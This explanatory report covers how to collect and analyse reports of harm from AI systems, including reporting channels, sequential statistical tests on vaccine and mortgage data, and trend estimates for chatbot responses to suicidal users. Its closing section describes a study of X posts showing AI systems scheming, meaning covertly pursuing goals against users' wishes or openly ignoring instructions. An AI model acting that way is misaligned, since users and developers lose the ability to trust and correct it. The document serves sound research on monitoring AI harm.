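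Fifteen reports over 34 years are easy to overlook among two million, and ASRS warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is. But the FAA also had air traffic records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that those records contained 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two local routes came within 1,000 feet of each other. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB faults the FAA for insufficient analysis and for failing to act on warnings from local controllers. NASA's independence makes pilots willing to report, but it also means that NASA can only pass warnings on and can't move a helicopter route itself.

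The agencies that run VAERS look for patterns more deliberately. They watch for side effects that appear unusually often in reports about a particular vaccine, then investigate whether the vaccine is the cause. In 1999, for example, reports of a bowel obstruction in infants helped lead to the withdrawal of a new rotavirus vaccine. VAERS was slower to show who was most at risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues think an early breakdown by age and sex would have revealed this sooner.

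MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, combines compulsory reports from companies and hospitals with voluntary ones from doctors and patients. Gailmard and colleagues credit the FDA's reporting programme for drugs and devices with helping to identify unsafe products and prompt recalls. But researchers who examined the MAUDE reports on about 950 devices with AI functions, approved between 2010 and 2023, found the system insufficient for judging whether such devices were safe and effective. This is probably partly because an AI error can be harder to recognise than a mechanical fault, such as a pump that stops working. When software misses a tumour on a scan, the error can look like a doctor's mistake or bad luck.

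The consumer-finance database has a different purpose, which is to get companies to answer individual complaints. If a customer complains about a bank charge, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards the complaint to the bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from patterns in the database, although the bureau has said that complaints inform its supervision and enforcement. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, so the data could be used for more than individual replies.

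NHTSA's crash reports come from the companies. The original order, from 2021, gave them one day to report the most serious crashes, and a 2025 amendment extended this to five days. Such reports can lead quickly to recalls, but the regulator depends on the company's honesty. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and then dragged her along the road. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. A bystander's report might have revealed the omission sooner, but the order covers only companies.

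For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a short, clearly defined list of severe events and letting users voluntarily report anything else. They warn that a vague definition would flood the agency with trivial cases. They would also send reports to existing agencies where possible, so reports about AI in medical devices would go to the FDA. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, also favours adverse event reporting and notes that existing regulators could address many of the risks such reporting uncovers. The two publications share several contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

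### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a general design for collecting reports about AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. An administrator makes the rules and collects reports about a single product or algorithm, called the evaluated system. The affected population is everyone who might have something to report about that system, including people who never use it themselves, such as patients whose doctor uses AI to write up appointments.

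The process has three steps:

1. Members of the affected population report specific experiences with the system.
2. The administrator analyses the reports together as they come in, to learn how the system behaves.
3. If the reports match a pattern that calls for action, the administrator acts.

In one hypothetical example, a nonprofit collects reports from people who applied to one bank for a loan. A single applicant couldn't show that the bank's algorithm rejects Black applicants with healthy finances unusually often, but the combined reports might suggest it. If they do, the nonprofit starts gathering evidence for a discrimination case.

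Most existing tools lack at least one of these elements. The incident databases cover all AI systems, so they can count news events but provide little information about how any one product behaves. Programmes that invite researchers to report flaws usually deal with each report separately. Anthropic's Clio software does analyse a single product, by grouping transcripts of conversations with the chatbot Claude. It can reveal unexpected uses, but it doesn't start from what users thought had gone wrong.

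### Who should run it

A developer is in the best position to fix a problem. OpenAI, for example, knows exactly when it changed ChatGPT and can restore an earlier version. But a developer can also define the problem narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. A subtler risk is that a company may use feedback from the thumbs-up buttons for training without examining it for evidence of harm.

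A business customer, such as a hospital that buys an AI product, has less control over the software but can change how its staff use it. Jessica Dai and Irene Chen, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on a study of a hospital system that collected doctors' comments on the notes an AI product had written for them. If such comments showed that the product often got the timing of medication wrong, the hospital could warn its doctors immediately and press the supplier for a correction. Collecting reports this way works best when the errors also harm the customer. An employer, by contrast, has little reason to collect complaints from the people its hiring software rejected.

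An outside body, such as a regulator or a nonprofit, can serve people whom neither company wants to hear from. But it usually knows nothing about the system beyond what the reports contain, can't fix the system itself, and needs publicity or the law to get a response. When the Mozilla Foundation collected reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted seeing, YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Funding is another weakness. Many such projects depend on grants, and UberCheats, a browser extension for drivers who suspected that Uber had underpaid them, no longer exists.

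For a consumer product, I expect a regulator or a nonprofit with legal backing to be the best administrator of a reporting system, because the CFPB shows that a law can force companies to answer complaints from the public. Neither of the other two administrators has to publish what it learns.

Most projects in "democratic" AI ask the public for its views while a company is still designing a system. Dai and colleagues also argue that people should be able to object collectively to a system already in use, just as citizens in a democracy can withdraw their consent after an election. But people who file complaints can't vote out a chatbot company, so a reporting system gives them real power only if somebody has to respond.

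Dai and colleagues also concede that the reports are a flawed source. People may never hear about the channel, may find it too much trouble to use, or may try to manipulate it. They can't report a harm they haven't noticed.

In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use. The closest efforts come from people who have experienced the harm themselves. The Human Line Project, a support group Etienne Brisson founded in Canada in 2025, has collected accounts from people who became delusional during long conversations with chatbots and from their families. Its accounts concern chatbots in general, whereas the design above would follow a single product and commit the administrator to act on certain patterns.

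### A channel for a companion chatbot

Suppose a nonprofit wants to set up such a reporting system for one companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend or romantic partner. It should count users' families and friends among the people affected, because a user who believes the chatbot's flattery is unlikely to complain about it. Someone close to the user, such as a partner, may notice a problem weeks before the user does. The reporting form has to be on a public website as well as in the app, so that families and friends can reach it.

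The form could be short:

| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| When did this happen, and which version of the app was it, if you know? | A rise in reports after an update points to the update |
| Did it happen to you or to someone you know? | Relatives see different things from users, and two people may report the same case |
| What did the chatbot say or do? Was it one answer, or did it build up over time? | A gradual change may not show in any single message |
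| What harm did it cause or nearly cause, and to whom? | Staff can read the most serious reports first |
| What should the chatbot have done instead? | The answer often clarifies the complaint |
| What is your age group? (optional) | The problem may mainly affect teenagers, for example |
| May we contact you, and with whom may we share your report? | Some people will want to warn others without involving the company |

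The page should also list crisis services, since some people who reach it will be in danger and a nonprofit can't read reports around the clock.

Requiring proof of use would exclude many of the people with the most to report. A mother who has seen her son's messages over his shoulder, for example, has no account or transcript. The nonprofit could accept every report but record what evidence supports it, if any, such as an exported conversation, a payment receipt or a screenshot. An export with dates is better evidence than a screenshot, which is easy to fake. Staff can then check whether a pattern in the full set also appears among the reports with good evidence.

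Transcripts from a companion app are likely to be intimate and may contain details about other people who never agreed to share them. Reporters should be able to describe the exchange in their own words or paste only the relevant part. An analyst should remove identifying details before anyone else sees the report, as ASRS analysts do. The nonprofit could store contact details separately and delete them once it has asked any follow-up questions. It should not promise complete secrecy, because a court might order it to hand over whatever it still holds.

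False reports could come from a rival company, from pranksters or from users angry about a price rise. Organised crowds already flood other websites with bad reviews. A confirmation email and a limit on reports from one address would stop the simplest attacks, and staff could look for identical wording and interview a random sample of reporters. Paying for each confirmed problem might bring in more reports but would also give people a reason to invent problems. Staff should not discard a report merely because it is the only one of its kind.

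The workload depends on how many users the app has. If it had a million and one in 10,000 filed a report each month, the nonprofit would receive 100 reports. At half an hour each, they would take 50 hours to read, which one employee could manage. At the same rate, a billion chatbot users would file 100,000 reports a month, roughly ten times as many as ASRS receives. The nonprofit would then need software to group similar reports and people to read a sample from each group.

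The nonprofit should announce in advance what will make it act. Any report of a death, a suicide attempt or sexual messages to a child could go to a senior staff member the next working day. For less serious problems, it might act after ten apparently independent reports of the same behaviour within 30 days, at least three of them with transcripts. Staff would then try to reproduce the behaviour and send the company a summary, giving it two weeks to reply. After that, they would publish their findings with any reply and notify a regulator if the behaviour might be illegal.

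A fixed rule makes it harder for the nonprofit to ignore an inconvenient pattern or to focus on whichever complaint is in the news. Ten is only a starting point, because the same number could be alarming for an app with 5,000 users and unremarkable for one with five million.

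## What a set of reports can show about harm

The number of reports about a system depends on three quantities:

reports = people exposed × harms per person × reports per harm

Whether a harm gets reported depends on several things, including whether the victim notices it. If a nonprofit receives 100 reports about a companion chatbot one month and 200 the next, the chatbot may have become more harmful, its user base may have doubled, or a television programme may have told existing users where to complain. An analyst can't distinguish these explanations from the reports alone. With some outside information, an analyst can work out whether one group suffers more than others, and sometimes whether a system is becoming more harmful or just more popular.

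### Comparing groups

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes a test for finding groups that suffer more than their share of harm. The test requires knowing each group's share of the reference population, which is everyone who could have filed a report. For a bank's loan software, that is everyone who applied for a loan. If Black women under 35 make up 10% of applicants, they should file about 10% of the reports, provided all groups suffer equally and report equally readily. The test flags a group if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, where the administrator chooses β.

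Because the test compares shares, nobody needs to know how many people the software harmed in total or what fraction of them reported it. But some groups may report more readily than others, so the administrator has to assume a limit on that difference. The reasoning has three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of the reports divided by its share of the population equals its reports per person divided by the average reports per person.
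2. Reports per person equal harms per person times reports per harm. The ratio in step 1 is therefore the group's relative risk (its harms per person divided by the average) times its reports per harm divided by the average.
3. If the ratio in step 1 is at least β, and the group files at most *b* times the average number of reports per harm, its relative risk is at least β/*b*.

In an example from Dai and colleagues, β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25. Since 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, a flagged group suffers at least 40% more harm than average.

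In a hypothetical example, a bank wrongly rejects 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants, and 400 of those 1,000 each file a report. One group makes up 10% of the applicants (1,000) but files 17.5% of the reports (70), so its share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the applicants. On average, people file 0.4 reports per wrongful rejection. If this group files 0.5, or 1.25 times the average, its 70 reports represent 140 wrongful rejections. The bank has then wrongly rejected 14% of the group, compared with 10% of all applicants.

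The administrator can't calculate *b* from the reports and has to take it from a survey or an educated guess. If *b* could be as large as β, a flag doesn't show any extra harm.

### Checking after every report

An administrator will want to check for patterns as reports arrive, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid for repeated checks. If each check has a 10% risk of a false alarm, an administrator who keeps checking will almost certainly get one eventually.

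Dai and colleagues solve this with a method based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that a group's share of the reports is at most β times its share of the population. After each report, the gambler's money changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (*x* − β × population share))

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the gambler bets. A rule from research on investment adjusts λ before each new report arrives, based on the reports so far.

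With a population share of 10%, a β of 1.75 and a λ of 0.5, each report from the group increases the gambler's money by about 41%, and each report from anyone else reduces it by about 9%. If the claim is true, at most 17.5% of reports come from the group, so on average the bets make no profit. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the £1 ever grows to £1/α is then at most α. For an α of 0.1, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of reaching £10, however long the betting lasts and however often anyone checks.

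To test many groups at once, the administrator runs a separate bet for each and raises the target to the number of groups divided by α. Dai and colleagues track the natural logarithm of the money, which starts at 0, and flag a group when it reaches

ln(number of groups/α)

With an α of 0.1, the target is £290 for 29 groups and £1,150 for 115 groups. Quadrupling the number of groups raises the logarithm of the target by only about a quarter, from 5.67 to 7.05, so an administrator can check many combinations of race, sex and age without waiting much longer. If 30% of the reports came from the group in the example, a gambler who kept λ at 0.5 would typically need about 140 reports to reach £290.

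If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test will still usually flag the larger one first, so over-representation of small minorities takes longest to detect.

Dai and colleagues also describe two simpler tests, which count a group's reports and flag the group when the count exceeds the expected number by some margin. One uses a wide margin and keeps the same guarantee against false alarms. The other uses a narrower margin and is usually faster, but its guarantee is only approximate.

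### Trials on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination, which came from VAERS, the American vaccine-safety system. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and set α at 0.1. They set β at 2, assuming that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

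Dai and colleagues then ran the reports, in their original order, through the tests. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β raised to 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports. The narrow-margin count needed 34 reports at a β of 2, and the wide-margin count needed 69. When they shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting test flagged at least one group within 100 reports in about 80 of those orders.

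The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, so these results have the benefit of hindsight. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' published cases could have prompted the same search in early 2021. Complaints about a chatbot arrive as free text, so somebody has to sort them into kinds of harm before the test can begin. The reference population was also approximate, because the government published vaccination rates by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied the two.

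Their second trial used records of American mortgage applications from 2019. Journalists had already found racial disparities in these records, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues divided about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm when the applicant's debts were low relative to their income.

Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated complaints in three ways. In the first simulation, 90% of the refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those with the worst finances did. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. The third reversed the first pattern, so most complaints came from people the lender had some reason to refuse. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the complaints.

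| Who complained | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The relative risks are for the first group flagged and were calculated from the full records. The slowest average leaves out one run in which the test had flagged no group after 40,000 reports. A modest increase in β made the test much slower, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which the mathematics permits.

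The first groups flagged had suffered well above the average rate of harm even when most complaints were poor evidence. This is a better result than the formula guarantees. In the simulation with mostly poor finances, one group filed 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm, so a β of 1.8 guaranteed a relative risk of only 1.8/2.7, or 0.67. But the simulations were easier than real life in one respect, because an applicant's chance of complaining depended only on finances. People of different races with the same finances were therefore equally likely to complain.

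### Unequal and false reports

In their work on aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues cite studies of existing systems in which groups often reported different problems at different rates. Suppose recent immigrants suffer twice the average harm from a benefits algorithm but file half as many reports per harm, perhaps because they fear the authorities. Their share of the reports then equals their share of the population, and the test will probably never flag them. Its guarantee covers only false alarms about over-representation, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that a group is safe.

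For false reports, Dai and colleagues derive a second formula:

share of the group harmed ≥ (β − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the rate at which harmed members of the group report and *f* is the rate at which unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. The formula holds as long as *t* is larger than *f*. With a β of 1.5, a *t* of 2 and an *f* of 1, the system has harmed at least half the group. If an organised campaign pushes *f* up to 1.5, that minimum falls to zero and a flag no longer shows that anyone in the group was harmed.

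Such a campaign needn't be large. If a group makes up 10% of users and honestly files 100 out of 1,000 reports, another 91 false reports in its name would raise its share above 17.5%, enough to exceed a β of 1.75. A company could also hide a real problem by submitting many false reports attributed to people outside the group. If the group had honestly filed 200 of the 1,000 reports, 143 of these false reports would bring its share back below 17.5%.

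Repeating the test on only the well-documented reports makes an attack harder, but some groups may be less likely to keep good evidence, which would change *b* again.

### More harmful or merely more used?

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for tracking whether a system is getting better or worse, which comparing groups doesn't reveal. It begins with a precisely worded "monitoring question" that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For the companion chatbot, the question might be "Among users under 18 who talk to the chatbot every week, how many receive sexual messages from it each quarter?" "Is the chatbot getting more dangerous for teenagers?" is too vague, because two analysts could count different things and both be right.

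The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two successive periods. Exposure means how much opportunity for harm there was, such as the number of users, decisions or conversations. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence for each estimate in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as with compulsory crash reports.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
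3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The analyst can divide estimated harm by estimated exposure to place the system on one of four trajectories. The weaker of the two estimates determines how confident the analyst can be in the result.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
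|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still at risk |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the present measures |

Reports can show a trend accurately even when they miss most cases, as long as they capture the same share of cases each year. If a database captures 1% of cases in each of two years, its counts are far too low, but the percentage change between them is accurate.

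### Chatbots and self-harm

The method's main trial concerned conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. They found no direct count, so they combined partial sources:

1. They estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot in a given week from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its American share and its share of web traffic to chatbots. The estimate rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
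2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also published test results for several of its models. From these, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
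4. Multiplying the conversations by these rates, month by month, gave about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and, for 2025, the 4 million mentioned earlier.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The trajectory is therefore "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more bad responses than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a trajectory does not indicate how large a harm is, so readers also need the underlying figures.

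The researchers then allowed for error by a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, and drew random values within roughly those margins. Harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the draws and rose in about 14%. They subtracted the second figure from the first, which left about 68%, and divided that between mitigating and escalating in proportion to the draws. They treated the rest as unclassifiable. The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

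These weights don't capture the main uncertainty. Each harm estimate is an exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so mistakes about the number of users largely cancel out when one harm estimate is divided by the other. The apparent improvement depends almost entirely on tests that OpenAI ran on its own models with especially challenging conversations. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many Gemini users had such conversations. The trend could be different for the companion apps popular with teenagers.

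### How 12 entries became 110,025 harms

Mengesha and colleagues also used the AI Incident Database to estimate a minimum number of harms. Their language model picked out the matching entries and estimated how many harms each described. It found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and counted two harms. It found 12 entries for 2025 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

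Besides the six individual cases, the 12 included three reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers. The other three were about general problems: a warning from the American Psychological Association, OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms, including self-harm. The last two account for nearly all of the total.

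A chart of these numbers would show harm growing at least 5,000-fold in a year, mostly because two sources mentioned large numbers. The number of individual cases in the OECD's monitor rose only from one to three. OpenAI's statement was about users' state of mind, not the chatbot's answers, so it measures exposure better than harm.

The method uses database totals only as a minimum. Even 110,025 is far below the main estimate of 4 million, so the mistake hardly affected this result. Such a mistake would matter more for a harm that databases record well, because the minimum would then be close to the estimate.

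### When to abstain

The method works best with compulsory reporting. Companies reported 537 crashes of self-driving vehicles to the American road-safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The distance driven grew faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The result was "mitigating", with a weight of 91%.

The three other cases in the paper's appendix all ended in abstention. One concerned wrongful arrests after facial recognition misidentified someone. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests a year from 2022 to 2024, but nobody keeps a full count of the facial recognition searches that state and local police run. Another concerned investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 in a year, but nobody counts the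 scams that people see and ignore. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of consumer fraud victims complain to a public body or a Better Business Bureau, so the true number of victims could be about 20 times the number of complaints.

In both cases the abstention shows which figures somebody should start collecting. It also keeps an analyst from assuming there is no harm because there is no data. According to Mengesha and colleagues, answering one monitoring question takes an hour or two, so a regulator or nonprofit could try several before deciding where to invest in better data.

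### Late reports and bursts of attention

Comparisons over time go wrong when reporting itself changes. Some reports arrive months late, so the most recent month always looks safer than it was. A news story can also bring in a wave of reports about old cases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow methods from disease surveillance to correct for both problems. Their model makes three adjustments to the counts in the AI Incident Database:

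1. **Delay.** The model uses the delays of past incidents to estimate how many recent ones are still missing. If 40% of incidents usually appear within a month and eight have appeared for last month, the corrected figure is 20.
2. **Exposure.** For self-driving cars, the model divides incidents by the miles driven. Nobody counts how often people use deepfake software, so the model uses the number of "stars" that programmers have given eight such programs on GitHub, with older stars counting for less.
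3. **Attention.** For deepfakes, the model also takes account of Google searches for the word and removes the part of any rise in incidents that follows the searches.

Software then assigns each month to one of six phases, which range from no recorded cases through rapid expansion to harm that is rare and under control.

California offers an unusually good check on the database, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database's incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly. Allowing two months for slow news coverage raised this to 0.199. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 means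 agreement no better than chance.

Late reporting was therefore not the main problem. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, whereas companies reported as many as 22 collisions. News coverage and collisions could also move in opposite directions. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, incidents in the database increased with the publicity, while Cruise's collisions dropped almost to zero.

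The California comparison didn't test the correction for attention, which Abraham and colleagues applied only to deepfakes. The database had few deepfake incidents until 2023, but the corrected figures jump in March 2022, and no official record exists to confirm that date. The jump also appeared when the researchers changed the model's settings, but this shows only that the calculation is stable. The link between searches and incidents was not statistically significant. More fundamentally, a real wave of harm also makes people search for information, so correcting for searches may remove some of the real harm from the figures.

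Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide which phase a harm has reached, using the model as one source of information. To show how this could work, they read the database's entries on self-driving cars themselves and pick out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The approach is sensible, but the demonstration is weak because they already had the official collision data and no independent panel took part.

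An organisation that collects its own reports can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people when the event happened, so that staff can measure the delay directly. Staff could also ask how each person heard about the form, and keep a log of news stories and changes to the app. If most of the people sending new reports heard about the form from a television programme and describe events from last year, the chatbot has probably not become more dangerous this month.

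### Establishing the cause

Even a real rise in harm among users doesn't prove the system caused it. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. If a chatbot had five million adult users, about 1,000 of them would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mental health. Some of them would have discussed their delusions with it beforehand, and their families might sincerely blame it.

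The vaccine trial has the same limitation. If young men get myocarditis more often than other people even without a vaccine, they will be over-represented in the reports whether or not the vaccine causes it. Researchers need to know how often the condition occurs in similar unvaccinated people, which reports about vaccinated people don't include.

Social media posts can reveal a change quickly without showing what caused it. Dai and colleagues describe a study of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which found many more posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An observer could have noticed the increase almost immediately, but without data on how people were using ChatGPT, nobody could tell from the posts whether the new model caused it or how common such uses were.

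A flagged pattern is therefore a reason to investigate. A chatbot company could compare similar users who had different versions of its product, and an outsider could try to reproduce the reported behaviour. A nonprofit whose test flags one group of loan applicants knows whose applications to examine. To show discrimination, it must compare applicants with similar finances, but the bank holds most of the records it would need.

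## Gathering evidence without the company's cooperation

An investigator who can't see a bank's records can still learn a good deal from outside, for example by asking loan applicants for their refusal letters. But the investigator first has to know that the bank uses software to decide on loans, and often nobody outside the bank knows this.

### Finding out which systems are in use

Some governments, including the Dutch and the British, publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use. The completeness of these registers is hard to measure without a separate full list of the systems in use. An investigator can make a rough check by looking up systems that news stories or court cases have revealed. If 12 out of 20 such systems appear, the register covers 60% of the well-known systems and probably a smaller share of the obscure ones.

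A legal duty to disclose doesn't guarantee a complete list of the software in use. Ojewale and colleagues urge American policymakers to ensure that existing federal transparency requirements "are actually implemented". A government register also won't list the software that a private landlord or employer uses.

A freedom-of-information request can fill some of the gaps, because the law obliges public bodies to release records on request, with exceptions such as trade secrets. Contracts are a good place to start, since they name the supplier and usually describe what the software is for. The investigator can then ask for test results, complaints and the instructions given to staff. The website MuckRock helps people file requests in the United States, but answers can take months and the laws mostly don't cover private companies. Journalists who don't yet know what to ask about can consult Algorithm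 Tips, a database of algorithms in use in the United States that might be worth investigating.

### Scraping, sock-puppet tests and data donation

Scraping means using a program to copy what a website shows. The program loads a page, picks out the parts the investigator wants, such as a price or an advert, saves them with the date and moves on to the next page. The saved records can prove that a company displayed something on a certain day, and scraping the same page repeatedly can reveal changes. Scraping can't show who saw the page or what happened to them.

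Scrapers depend on a page's layout, so they can break when it changes. If a shop moves its prices to another part of the page, the scraper may record nothing or, worse, the wrong number. Some sites offer an official interface for requesting data, which is more stable, but the site can change what it charges for access. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that Reddit and Twitter (now X) had started charging heavily for access because AI companies were copying so much text to train their models.

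In a sock-puppet test, the investigator uses accounts or automated browsers that imitate users. The pharmacy chatbot from earlier sections would be easy to test this way:

1. The investigator writes two versions of a parent's question that differ only in the unit of weight. One child weighs 44 pounds and the other 20 kilograms, which is almost exactly the same.
2. A browser-automation program such as Selenium asks each version 50 times, in a new session each time, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance.
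3. The program saves every answer with the time and the exact wording of the question.
4. The investigator compares the doses.

If the chatbot doubles the dose in 48 of the 50 conversations that use pounds and in none of those that use kilograms, the unit is almost certainly the cause. The test can't show how many parents use pounds or whether any child took the wrong dose. It fails if the website recognises and blocks automated visitors, and it can mislead if the company updates the chatbot halfway through. The invented users may also be unlike any real ones. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that altering a system's inputs at random can similarly produce combinations that no actual user has.

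Data donation gathers evidence from real users. Volunteers install a browser extension that copies what a service shows them, or they download their own history and send it to the investigators, who remove personal details and look for patterns. The Mozilla Foundation's study of YouTube recommendations used such an extension. The Markup, a nonprofit American newsroom, built a tool called Citizen Browser to record what Facebook showed a panel of users.

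Donated records show what a system did to real people over time. They are therefore the most promising of the three methods for studying a companion chatbot, whose worst effects may take weeks of private conversation to appear. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their conversations may contain private information about other people. The company can also block the project, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of researchers who were collecting adverts from volunteers.

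### Sock puppets on Instagram and TikTok

In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe a sock-puppet study of two of the most widely used AI systems, the software that chooses posts for Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed. They ran controlled accounts during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, and recorded every post the apps sent to these accounts, along with the attached technical data. They then requested exactly the same posts through the companies' official research interfaces.

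Much of the material was missing from the platforms' research interfaces. Meta, which owns Instagram, excludes accounts with too few followers from its interface, and that rule alone removed 49.35% of the Instagram posts in the study. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable to researchers within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of the lost posts had already reached millions of views. Stories and live streams that vanish after 24 hours never reached the interfaces, because new material could take up to four days to arrive.

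The posts that remained came with less information. TikTok's website transmits 186 data fields, and its research interface provides 32 of them. The figures for a single Instagram post are 236 and 100. Many of the missing fields are probably trivial, so the counts slightly exaggerate the loss, but others are labels showing that the company had moderated a post, reduced its reach or marked it as AI-generated. Investigators need these labels to find out what the company did about a harmful post.

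The percentages describe what a set of artificial accounts received around two elections, and other users' feeds may contain a different mix. That hardly weakens the main finding that the official data omit a large share of what the apps show, especially the posts someone studying harm would want.

### 698 incidents from posts on X

Investigators can also collect evidence that users have already published. People who see a chatbot or agent do something alarming often post a screenshot or a link to the conversation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for such posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund funded the work.

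The researchers were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the system's users or developers want. Until then, most of the evidence for scheming came from laboratory experiments, which critics had called artificial. They also counted behaviour that was covert or showed a conflicting goal, but not both, such as openly ignoring an instruction, and called it "scheming-related".

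Their software worked in four stages:

1. **Collection.** It searched for posts that mentioned AI together with either a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock, and that included an image or a link to a chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. **Pre-screening.** A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. The researchers instructed it to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 posts remained.
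3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its screenshots and gave the evidence a score from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more.
4. **Incident analysis.** The researchers merged posts about the same event and left out experiments, which reduced the 895 posts to 698 incidents.

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper's summary are just the posts that the cheap model kept. Most contained no good evidence.

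A post with no screenshot or link to a conversation was supposed to score 0. A score of 3 meant that an ordinary error was at least as likely as scheming. When in doubt, the model had to choose the lower score and assume a mistake. The incidents scored as follows:

| Score | What the evidence had to show | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence that points to scheming-related behaviour more than to an ordinary error, though it may be partial, minor or of uncertain credibility | 516 |
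| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both covert and against the user's wishes | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic behaviour | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the incidents sit exactly on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 6, the total would have been 182.

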